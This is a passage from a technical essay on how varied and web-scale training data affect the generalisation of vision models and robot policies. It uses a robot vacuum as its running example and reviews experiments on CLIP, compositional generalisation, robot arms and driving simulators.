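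Some versions of the model practised on one object in an increasing number of scenes, and others on an increasing number of objects with one scene each. Variety in scenes helped most with new scenes, and variety in objects helped most with new objects. But practice with more objects eventually raised performance above the original model's on both, while practice with one object in 16 scenes hardly did so on new objects. Korniak and colleagues suggest that a new object can require a new way of grasping, while a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees. The advantage of varying objects may therefore be smaller for a robot vacuum, which doesn't grasp anything.

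When the team increased both kinds of variety together, up to 144 combinations, success rose by as much as 58 percentage points on new scenes and 39 points on new objects. But the gains were uneven. The robot got better at picking up forks and knives when the training set included spatulas, and better at atomisers when it included soap dispensers and salt shakers. The training method that worked best overall left the robot well below its starting level on wine bottles. In the first section's sum over kinds of situation, the new data lowered the error rate for some kinds and raised it for another. A foil balloon looks like few other things on a floor, so training on other objects would probably help the robot less with balloons than training on spatulas helped it with forks.

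*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* disputes the idea that more diverse data are always better, but its first experiment supports variety. The researchers trained a policy on each of three equal-sized subsets of a large collection of demonstrations. The policy trained on few scenes scored 0.33 on average, and the one trained only on the tasks most relevant to the test scored 0.36. The policy trained on a random sample across all tasks and scenes scored 0.46, even though its subset contained fewer demonstrations of the skills the test required.

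Variety among robots mattered less. The researchers compared a policy trained on one type of robot with a policy trained on a well-known collection of data from 22 types, after adapting both to other robots. In one simulated test, the multi-robot policy did slightly better with 125 new examples per task, but the single-robot policy matched it with 250 and surpassed it with more. The single-robot policy also did better on four of five tasks with a real robot that it had not trained on. Because the two collections differed in quality as well as variety, the comparison shows that a policy can do well without variety among robots, but not that such variety is useless.

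Variety among the demonstrators hurt performance. Different people make the same movement at different speeds, so the policy was trained on conflicting actions for nearly identical images. Evening out the speeds raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain the researchers had got from using 2.5 times as much training data.

In the first section's notation, new homes add variety to the inputs x, the kind of variety the robot will face in use. Inconsistent demonstrators instead add variety to the answer y for the same x, which makes the right answer harder to learn. The people who label a vacuum's images can cause the same problem. If some label slippers as shoes and others as clothes, adding more labellers will not make the model's predictions about slippers any more certain.

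Evidence from videos of people is more mixed. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and colleagues (2026), who kept the number of video clips at 200,000 and found no consistent gain from making scenes, objects or interactions more diverse. Amirian and colleagues also cite a test on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations from 564 scenes, in which training on fewer scenes with the same amount of data led to worse performance under unfamiliar conditions. The results may differ because robot demonstrations, unlike videos of people, show the exact movements that a policy must learn.

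Data from one scene can improve a robot's performance in others. Fang and colleagues had people record corrections wherever a block-sorting policy seemed about to fail, which was up to twice as data-efficient as collecting ordinary demonstrations. In their tests, 48 corrections from a single scene raised the score in three other scenes from 0.66 to 0.87. When the 48 corrections came from all four scenes, the score in those three was 0.93, but the score in the first scene was 0.81 instead of 0.86. Most of the improvement in the three scenes therefore did not require any data from them.

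### From pouring water to avoiding a balloon

All of these experiments score whole tasks, so they don't directly measure perception errors. A bottle can slip from the gripper even if the policy has located it perfectly. A good policy can also make up for poor perception. Wu and colleagues tested this by deleting 60% of the boxes that their detector drew around the target. The average score fell from 89.4% to 25.7%. In a version that also kept the first image of the target throughout the run, the same deletions lowered the score only from 90.5% to 80.8%. When a score rises with more varied data, the policy may have become better at interpreting images, or better at coping when it misinterprets them.

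The new places were also not very different from the old ones. Lin and colleagues advise collectors to avoid dark areas and blank walls, because the gripper's tracking system can fail there, and to keep other moving things out of the camera's view. A robot vacuum, by contrast, has to work in the dark under beds and around moving cats. The new objects in their tests were always new examples of kinds the policy had trained on, such as bottles, mugs and computer mice, so the tests included nothing comparable to the foil balloon.

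Eight test places are also a small sample of the world's rooms. The pouring policy trained on 32 pairs succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, or 85%. If the trials were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%, but trials in the same room have a lot in common, so the uncertainty is greater. The policy succeeded every time in four of the eight places but only twice in five attempts in another.

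Measuring the rate of rare failures takes too many trials to be practical. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 40 perfect trials, the rate could still be 7%. Wu and colleagues gave each policy 480 trials, and even if all of them had succeeded, the rate could still be 0.6%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about 3 million perfect trials, or more than eleven years of continuous running at two minutes per trial.

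If the power law for the mouse task held indefinitely, an error of one in a million would require about 850 million pairs of places and objects, and nobody knows whether it holds even to a thousand pairs. Yet a fleet of a million vacuums, each passing ten objects a day, would face a one-in-a-million situation about ten times a day.

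## Whether web-scale image training generalises or only covers more

No company will record demonstrations in hundreds of millions of rooms, but the web already holds billions of photographs, many with captions. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy depended on a model trained on a large collection of photographs, and models trained on web images do far better than older ones on test pictures meant to be unfamiliar. These models may have learned features that carry over to new conditions, or the web may be so large that the "new" conditions were already in the training data. Features that carry over would help a robot vacuum even in conditions that nobody has photographed, while coverage alone would not. This matters because few people photograph their homes from a few centimetres above the floor.

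### Learning from captions

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of an image and a caption. One network turns the image into features, and another turns the caption into a list of features of the same length. Training takes N pairs at a time and adjusts both networks so that each image matches its own caption better than the others in the batch. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features of image i and caption j, scaled to length 1, the model's probability that caption j belongs to image i is

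$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{u_i \cdot v_k/\tau}}$$

where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. Training raises p(i|i), the probability of the right caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images.

To classify a photograph, an engineer writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a sock", and software picks the caption whose features are closest to those of the photograph. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the engineer supplies no labelled examples. A vacuum maker could add "a photo of a foil balloon" to the list without photographing any balloons. Whether the model then recognises foil balloons depends on what it learned from its 400 million training pairs.

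The usual tests use ImageNet's classes with different kinds of pictures. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that researchers picked because a standard ImageNet-trained network misclassified them. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.

### Deleting the look-alikes

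Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts accuracy on these harder pictures fairly well. CLIP does much better on the harder pictures than this relationship predicts. Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced this advantage to the distribution of CLIP's training data and found that the captions, the training objective and the size of the dataset mattered little. They did not establish which property of the distribution was responsible.

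One possible explanation for CLIP's generalisation was that the web data contained near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web. About 3% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified up to 69% of sketches correctly when LAION contained a duplicate, but only 35% when it contained nothing similar.

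The team then deleted the look-alikes from LAION. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar than that, so that what remained was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. After retraining from scratch, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model as accurate as CLIP on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches, so the look-alikes explained roughly 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP beat that prediction.

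Few training images closely resembled ObjectNet's test images, and removing them changed the score by only 0.3 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data help it learn features that generalise better.

Another of their results fits the coverage explanation better. They trained a model on only the 100 million images most similar to six ImageNet test sets, which were half of the full collection. On those tests, it roughly matched a model trained on the full collection.

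The deletions also had a limitation, which the team acknowledged. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and teapots, so the model could still learn from those what sketches look like. Removing every sketch seemed impractical at the time because it was unclear what counts as a sketch. A photograph of a tattooed arm, for example, also contains a drawing.

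### Deleting every drawing

A year later, the same five researchers and two colleagues separated natural images from renditions anyway, using texture as the criterion (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They counted pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back, as ambiguous. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, and the team used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the images each accepted from a held-out set were correct. Of 200 million images, the classifiers accepted 57 million as natural and 16 million as renditions, and the remaining 64% went unused.

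Running the classifiers on the data from the 2023 experiment showed that at least 6.4% of the images, about 11 million, were still renditions. The researchers call this *domain contamination*, where a domain is a family of images that share a style or source. The training data no longer contained close copies of the test images, but it still contained images from the same domain.

The team then trained CLIP on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over several test sets that the team had also cleaned of pictures from the wrong domain. The natural average includes ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the rendition average includes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

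| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample, even though the team estimated that only 8% to 14% of that sample, or about 4.5 to 8 million pictures, were renditions. Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Between 4 million and 57 million training images, the model without renditions consistently reached only about 0.4 times the accuracy of its counterpart on most of the rendition test sets.

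In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on photographs got 17.8% right on the rendition test sets. Guessing would get less than 1% right, because these sets have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so the model must have learned something from photographs that also applies to drawings. Their conclusion that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains is therefore a little too strong.

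Their mixing experiments support this milder reading. When they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But a small number of renditions still helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. The recommended mixture is one to three photographs per rendition in the paper's text but one to three renditions per photograph in a figure caption, so only an even mix fits both.

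The team did not check whether the same objects appear in the photographs and the renditions, so missing objects could explain part of the drop. They probably don't explain most of it, because the model trained on photographs did well on natural test images with largely the same classes.

It is less clear how far the result applies to a robot vacuum. The researchers expect it to hold for other domains, but photographs and drawings are unusually easy to separate. Removing drawings did not reduce CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. CLIP may cope with odd camera angles because its features transfer, or because the web has many photographs taken at odd angles. Testing this would require removing all of those photographs from the training data, and it isn't obvious which angles count as odd.

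### Eggnog and the potter's wheel

A similar dispute concerns rare objects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in the training data of CLIP and similar models. An image-caption pair counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and a separate image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the models' performance on each concept. On average, accuracy followed a straight line in the logarithm of the frequency f:

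$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b, whereas the power law for robot arms divides the error by a fixed factor. If a model recognises an object 40% of the time after 1,000 examples and 50% after 10,000, reaching 70% would take a million examples. The trend persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

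Web data are badly suited to such a rule because more than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. Different datasets also lacked much the same concepts, with correlations in concept frequency between 0.63 and 0.97, so collecting more web images would mostly add more of what is already common. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for the more powerful models.

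These comparisons are between different concepts, so they don't prove that rarity causes the errors. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes and would probably be difficult to identify even with plenty of training photographs.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports exceptions to the trend in a CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned images from Flickr. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 29 appeared fewer than ten times in the captions, yet the model reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. It recognised a potter's wheel 72% of the time after a single mention, and the kuvasz, a dog breed that the captions apparently never mentioned, 48% of the time.

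Some of these counts may be too low, because the search could have missed unusual spellings and a picture can show a potter's wheel that its caption doesn't mention. The results also range from 0% to 100% across the 29 classes, with an average of 48%. Wen and colleagues agree that rare classes do worse on average. A low count therefore suggests that the model is more likely to fail on an object, but doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

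They also found one reason CLIP performs better on rare classes than an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at each training step, which repeatedly biases its predictions towards the common classes. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch. In the team's experiments, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained about 600 classes. When they trained an ordinary classifier to choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes also shrank. The training method can therefore matter for rare objects, even if it made little difference to the shifts that Alex Fang and colleagues studied.

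In another experiment, the team took 450,000 captioned images and cut some classes down to one example or none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this dataset failed on those classes. It did much better with a caption network taken from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The improvement therefore still depended on coverage, which came from the earlier training data.

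### Larger datasets and simple distortions in 2026

Accuracy on these test sets has since risen a lot. *TuringViT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model that the carmaker XPeng uses in its cars and humanoid robot. The larger version scores 81.1% on ObjectNet and 89.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 44.1% and 31.4% for a small version of OpenAI's original CLIP.

The team trained a smaller version on 20 million, 100 million and 850 million image-caption pairs, using the same recipe each time. Accuracy rose on all six test sets, most on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, with no clear sign of levelling off. They describe the gains as a power law, although three dataset sizes are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

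They also report the results of other improvements to the data and training. The table shows accuracy for the same smaller version, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Image-caption pairs | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web captions | 25 million | 36.6 | 45.6 |
| Better captions, written by other models | 25 million | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| Images of varied size and shape | 25 million | 62.3 | 75.0 |
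| Randomly altered images | 25 million | 63.1 | 75.4 |
| Poor pairs filtered out | 20 million | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Many more pairs and a stage at full image size | 850 million | 75.7 | 84.4 |
| A final stage with 2 million video and image samples | 850 million | 79.7 | 87.9 |

The first four changes halved the error on ObjectNet, from 63.4% to 31.5%, while the number of pairs fell by a fifth. Using more than 40 times as many pairs and adding a training stage then cut the remaining error by less than a quarter. The final 2 million samples removed another sixth. Many of them were video clips, which can show the same object from several sides as the camera moves. Pantazis and Salvaris likewise matched a robot's different views of one shoe.

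The model depended on more data than the pair counts include. Before training on captions, it learned to reproduce the features of an existing CLIP model, so some of what the CLIP model had learned from its own training data carried over.

The results don't settle the dispute about drawings either. *TuringViT* reports 95.3% on ImageNet-R, but the training images come from large public web collections, and the recipe has no step to remove renditions. The larger version still trails SigLIP2, which was trained on 10 billion pairs, on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The XPeng team's explanation is about coverage. They suspect that their smaller dataset contains too few unusual viewpoints, renditions and sketches, and expect more of them to help.

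Models that score well on these test sets can also have odd weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. They altered the pictures in 133 ways and compared the models' answers with those they gave for the originals. On a test of everyday visual questions, the models answered 85% to 91% correctly with unaltered pictures.

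Most mild alterations did little harm, but a mild "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if it was taken through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. Strong darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 strongest distortions, and the worst losses, of up to 34 points, came from resampling or warping the image. The model with the largest loss scored 88.4% with the original pictures and 40.0% with no picture, so a single distortion removed about 70% of the benefit of having an image.

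Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Within one model family, the worst loss was 26.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 29.4 points for one with 30 billion. Saxena and colleagues attribute the differences more to the design of each family than to size. These results are compatible with the gains from more data, because a training set can contain far more objects and viewpoints but still include few blurred or warped pictures.

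### Web images and the view from the floor

A vacuum maker that starts from a web-trained model, or from a small model that imitates one, would see the most improvement on objects missing from its own photographs. Shops and owners post pictures of foil balloons, tortoises and Christmas tree skirts, so these are much more common on the web than in robot images. In the first section's invented table, halving the error rate on objects the maker never photographed would prevent about a quarter of all mistakes.

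People usually photograph objects from standing or sitting height, in decent light, with the object near the middle, but a robot vacuum's camera may show a ribbon from the side at close range, half hidden by carpet fibres. On Pantazis and Salvaris's robot images, features learned from ImageNet alone did much worse than features learned from home images. ImageNet is much smaller than LAION, so a web-scale model might do better than ImageNet features even without training on robot images. None of the CLIP or *TuringViT* tests used floor-level pictures, so they can't show how large any improvement would be.

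Strong darkening did little harm to the vision-language models, so poor light may be less of a problem than it seems. But darkening a good photograph in software preserves much of its detail. A camera under a sofa collects little light, so its pictures are noisy, and they blur if it uses a longer exposure while the robot moves. Dust on the lens also softens the image. A maker could measure these effects separately by photographing the same objects with the robot's own camera in daylight and under the sofa, with a clean lens and a dirty one.

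In the experiments with drawings, models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings, which gives some reason to think that a modest number of robot images would help a lot. Floor-level views may be easier to learn than drawings because they keep the texture of real objects, but this is a guess. Only tests on robot images could show how many a maker would need.

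## Whether every combination of conditions must be in the data

Two kinds of light and two states of the lens make four combinations, and a vacuum maker can photograph an object in all four. But each added factor multiplies the number. If the maker distinguishes 200 kinds of object, 50 floors, 20 kinds of lighting, 30 camera angles, 20 ways for furniture to hide part of the object and 5 levels of dirt on the lens, there are 600 million combinations. A million images, roughly what iRobot had for the j7, could include at most one in 600 of them. If a model needs an example of every combination, no company will ever collect enough data.

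### Thirteen parameters

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, made the general version of this argument. They imagined a graphics program that draws a single object, with 13 parameters for things like the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. By their estimate, that is 10³⁰ times as many as any dataset contained at the time. A person takes in only about a billion images a year, at 30 per second. The number of possible images is even larger for scenes with several objects, which can partly hide one another. Yuille and Liu concluded that datasets may never be big enough to train or test deep networks "in their current forms".

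Vision models can fail on combinations of conditions that are missing from their training data. One detector's score for finding a sofa, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in a jungle, a network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because its training images rarely showed monkeys with guitars.

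The figure of 10³⁹ assumes 1,000 values for each parameter. With 10 values, the total is 10¹³, which is still far too many images to photograph. Many of the 10³⁹ images would also look the same to a person, and Yuille and Liu accept that networks are good at interpolating between similar training images. They also exempt tasks in which little varies. In medical scans, for example, the pancreas is always close to the duodenum, whereas the objects on a living-room floor have no such fixed arrangement.

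### Covering pairs instead of everything

A model may not need training images of every combination of conditions. If dim light changes the appearance of every object in much the same way, the model can learn this effect from images of shoes and apply it to socks. The training data then needs to include every object and every kind of light, but not every object in every kind of light.

Yuille and Liu's program has 13 parameters with 1,000 values each, which makes 13,000 individual values, compared with 10^39 full combinations. If some parameters interact in pairs, the training set should also include every pair of values. There are 78 pairs of parameters and a million pairs of values for each, or 78 million in all. The number of images needed is smaller than these counts, because a single image shows 13 values and 78 pairs at once.

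| What the images must include | Number of items | Fewest images that could include them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 13,000 | 1,000 |
| Every pair of values | 78 million | about 1 million |
| Every triple of values | 286 billion | at least 1 billion |
| Every full combination | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |

A little arithmetic shows how a million images can include every pair. Label each image with two whole numbers, a and b, that run from 0 to 1,008, and set parameter i to

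$$(a + i\,b) \bmod 1009$$

which means the remainder after dividing by 1,009. Because 1,009 is prime, any values of any two parameters occur together in exactly one image. This takes 1,009² = 1,018,081 images, and it even allows nine extra values per parameter. For the vacuum with 600 million combinations, the number of images needed to include every pair is somewhere between 10,000 and 30,700.

Ordinary datasets cover combinations much less efficiently because they repeat common pairs. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in the 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M. Most pairs never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. A dataset maker who wants every pair therefore has to include the missing ones deliberately.

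Including a pair once also doesn't guarantee that a network learns from it. The more important question is whether the network's features keep the factors apart. In the ideal case, each factor makes its own contribution to the features and the contributions add up. If f stands for the features of an image, then

$$f(\text{sock, rug}) = f(\text{sock, tiles}) + f(\text{shoe, rug}) - f(\text{shoe, tiles})$$

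The three images on the right determine the features of the fourth, so a model can handle a sock on a rug without any training image of one. Uselis and colleagues proved that in this ideal case, with two factors, each value needs to appear in only two combinations. With 50 objects and 50 floors, 100 of the 2,500 combinations would be enough. The proof also requires the contributions to be independent of one another, which takes at least 2n − 1 features for n values per factor. Pantazis and Salvaris's network has 512 features, which would allow at most 256 values per factor.

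### Cars from the front and from the side

Real networks don't start out with such features. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks learn them from varied data. Suppose a network's training images show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. Can it recognise a Thunderbird from the side?

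The team trained networks to identify both the object and the viewpoint. One dataset had computer-generated street scenes showing five car models from five directions, and another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. The team set aside some combinations of object and viewpoint for testing, then trained on a growing share of the others while keeping the total number of images fixed. As that share grew, accuracy rose substantially on the unseen combinations but fell somewhat on those in the training data. The team attributes the drop to the greater variety of images within each class.

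Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose even when the team began with the training viewpoints closest to the test viewpoints and then added more and more distant ones. This suggests that a larger share of combinations does not help only by bringing the training viewpoints closer to the test viewpoints. Adding more images of the same combinations helped only up to a point. Accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off at 3,400 images for the cars and 70,000 for the toys, and the researchers used those numbers as the dataset sizes.

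Two separate networks, one for the object and one for the viewpoint, also did far better on unseen combinations than a single network that shared its features between the tasks, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons in total. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better, so an engineer who tested only on those would probably choose the wrong design.

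The main experiments used small grids of 25 to 81 combinations, and the largest training sets included most of them. Co-author Tomotake Sasaki says in a CBMM video about the work, *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022), that a dataset covering all possible conditions is "very difficult or perhaps infeasible" to collect. A vacuum maker therefore needs to know what happens when most combinations are missing from the training data.

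### When most of the grid is missing

Uselis and colleagues studied this with simple images, such as coloured digits and three-dimensional shapes. They varied two factors and controlled how many values of one appeared with each value of the other. Networks trained from scratch on fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was about 60% to 80%. It passed 90% on most datasets only when training included more than 75% of the combinations. For Yuille and Liu's program, covering 75% of the combinations is as unattainable as covering all of them.

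In another test, the researchers used up to four times as many images without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This result was almost inevitable because each value of one factor appeared with only one value of the other. If every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, for example, a network can identify the digits by colour alone, and training it on more red 3s does not correct this.

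Networks pretrained on large image collections did better. The team took features from CLIP and DINOv2, estimated each value's contribution to them from just two combinations, and added these contributions to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one of the two factors more than 90% of the time, but accuracy on other factors was much lower. CLIP was best with colour and DINOv2 with shape.

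A later proof suggests that generalizing to unseen combinations can require additive features. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) considered a fixed image network with a simple linear classifier on top. Suppose the classifier gets every combination right whichever permitted set of examples it trains on, and its probabilities don't depend on that choice. If each factor has two values, the features must then be additive, and different factors must change them in perpendicular directions. These are strict conditions that real models meet only roughly. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO have features with this structure to some extent, and the more closely a model's features match it, the better the model does on unseen combinations.

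### Forks, containers and table heights

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a robot arm in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. The arm had to put a fork into a container, and the team varied the fork, its position, the container, the table's height and the table's surface. With four values for each factor, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The team collected demonstrations for only 16: a standard set-up and the 15 that differ from it in one factor.

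They then changed two factors at once, which never happened in the training demonstrations. The table shows how many of the new combinations the arm handled, for five of the ten pairs of factors and for all ten pairs in total. In the first and last columns, the policy also learned from BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations.

| Factors changed together | 16 set-ups plus earlier robot data | 16 set-ups only | One set-up plus earlier robot data |
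|---|---|---|---|
| Fork type and table height | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Fork type and table surface | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Container and table height | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Fork position and table surface | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Fork position and table height | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All ten pairs | 59 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 22 of 90 |

The arm therefore managed about two-thirds of the unseen pairs, but only with both varied demonstrations and earlier data. It did worst when fork position and table height were paired, because both change the movement needed to grasp the fork, so a new combination calls for a grasp that no demonstration contained. Gao and colleagues suggest covering such pairs more thoroughly and relying on the policy to combine the others.

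They also trained a policy on a different group of 16 set-ups, changing one factor at a time but leaving earlier changes in place, which gave more varied combinations. With the earlier robot data added, this policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials in two new kitchens, compared with 1 of 40 for the policy trained on a single set-up.

Some of the factors that affect a robot vacuum's images also interact physically. Dirt on the lens does little harm in even light, but it can spread the glare of a low lamp across the whole image. A black cable is much harder to detect on a dark patterned rug than on pale tiles. It is more important to photograph these combinations than combinations of, say, sock colour and room size.

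A maker can also remove a factor through the robot's design. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one condition at a time for simulated robot arms. When they moved the external camera, the success rate of a policy that also used a camera on the arm's wrist fell from 97.1% to 59.7%. The success rate of a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. The wrist camera helped because moving the external camera didn't affect its view. A vacuum's body fixes the height and tilt of its camera, so the training data has fewer viewpoints to cover.

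### Night, rain and city streets

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied more factors in a driving simulator built from recorded drives: scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user. They trained most policies only on dry rural roads with cars on summer days, then tested them with one, two or three factors changed. Some policies used features from BLIP-2, CLIP or DINO, which were pretrained on large image collections. The table shows average success rates in percent.

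| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer without pretrained features | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Convolutional network without pretrained features | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |

With pretrained features, extra changes did not cause performance to collapse. Three changes appear to do no more harm than one, but the averages are hard to compare because they cover different conditions. For the BLIP-2 policy, the three-change average covers only three conditions, including a snowy rural road with animals, where the policy scored 98.7%. The one-change average includes dry city streets by day, its worst condition, at 60.6%.

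The changes did not act independently. Averaged over policies, moving from country to city reduced success by 31%, and so did moving from day to night. If these effects were independent, the two changes together would reduce success by 52% (1 − 0.69 × 0.69). The actual reduction was 28.6%, less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may restore useful edges in the image. By contrast, moving from a spring day to a summer night reduced success by 81%. That figure comes from policies trained on spring data, which were weaker overall, so the interaction may be smaller than it seems.

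They also added training conditions for the BLIP-2 policy. In the table, each training set includes the ones to its left. Conditions are dry summer roads with cars unless stated otherwise.

| Test condition | Trained on rural day | Plus rural night | Plus city day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| City day | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| City day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| City night, animals | 86.0 | – | 86.8 |
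| Rural autumn day, animals | 99.2 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Rural winter day, snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

Adding rural nights raised success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although neither training condition included a city. Some other conditions got slightly worse. If each figure comes from 100 independent drives, chance would produce a gap of at least 9.5 points about one time in six. The jump in the rainy city, from 78.7% to 93.1%, is more convincing. No training set contained rain, so the policy must have combined what it learned about cities with an existing ability to handle rain. On city nights with animals, however, training on both cities and nights hardly helped.

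Adding more recordings of the same condition helped less. The paper reports a gain of 11.8 points when the number of recorded drives rose from 5 to 14, but the 5 were from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points. All these results come from a simulator, and each test drive lasted less than seven seconds (at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second).

### How much of the 2018 argument survives

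Yuille and Liu were right that nobody can collect every combination, but a model doesn't always fail on the missing ones. The robot arm and the driving policies often succeeded on combinations absent from their task data. Yuille and Liu left open whether deep networks can learn features that separate the different properties of an image, and the measurements of CLIP and DINO now show that they can to some extent.

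Several of Yuille and Liu's other doubts are now out of date. They wrote that most networks could do only the task they were designed for, and that almost all needed labelled data. DINO learned its features without labels and CLIP learned from web captions, and researchers now use the same features to classify photographs and steer simulated cars. Yuille and Liu also found the results of neural image generators disappointing, which few people would say today. Their concern about unfamiliar viewpoints has held up better. Models have become much more accurate on photographs taken from odd angles, but moving one camera still made several of the robot policies that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 fail.

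Their point about testing is also hard to answer. A model may well handle most of the 600 million combinations on a vacuum's list, but its maker can't check them all. Suppose the maker tests it on 10,000 photographs, chosen so that every kind of object appears on every floor. There are 200,000 combinations of object, floor and lighting, and each photograph shows one, so the test leaves out at least 95% of them. If the robot misses a black cable only on a dark rug under a sofa, the test will probably not reveal the failure.

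## Why rare situations remain after very large collections

Suppose a robot vacuum comes across a black cable on a dark rug under a sofa in one of every 100,000 cleaning runs. A test with 10,000 photographs would probably not include that combination, and a much larger training set might not either. We can calculate how large a collection must be before we can expect it to include one.

### How many runs it takes to see something once

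If a situation occurs in a run with probability p, the run lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them lack it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

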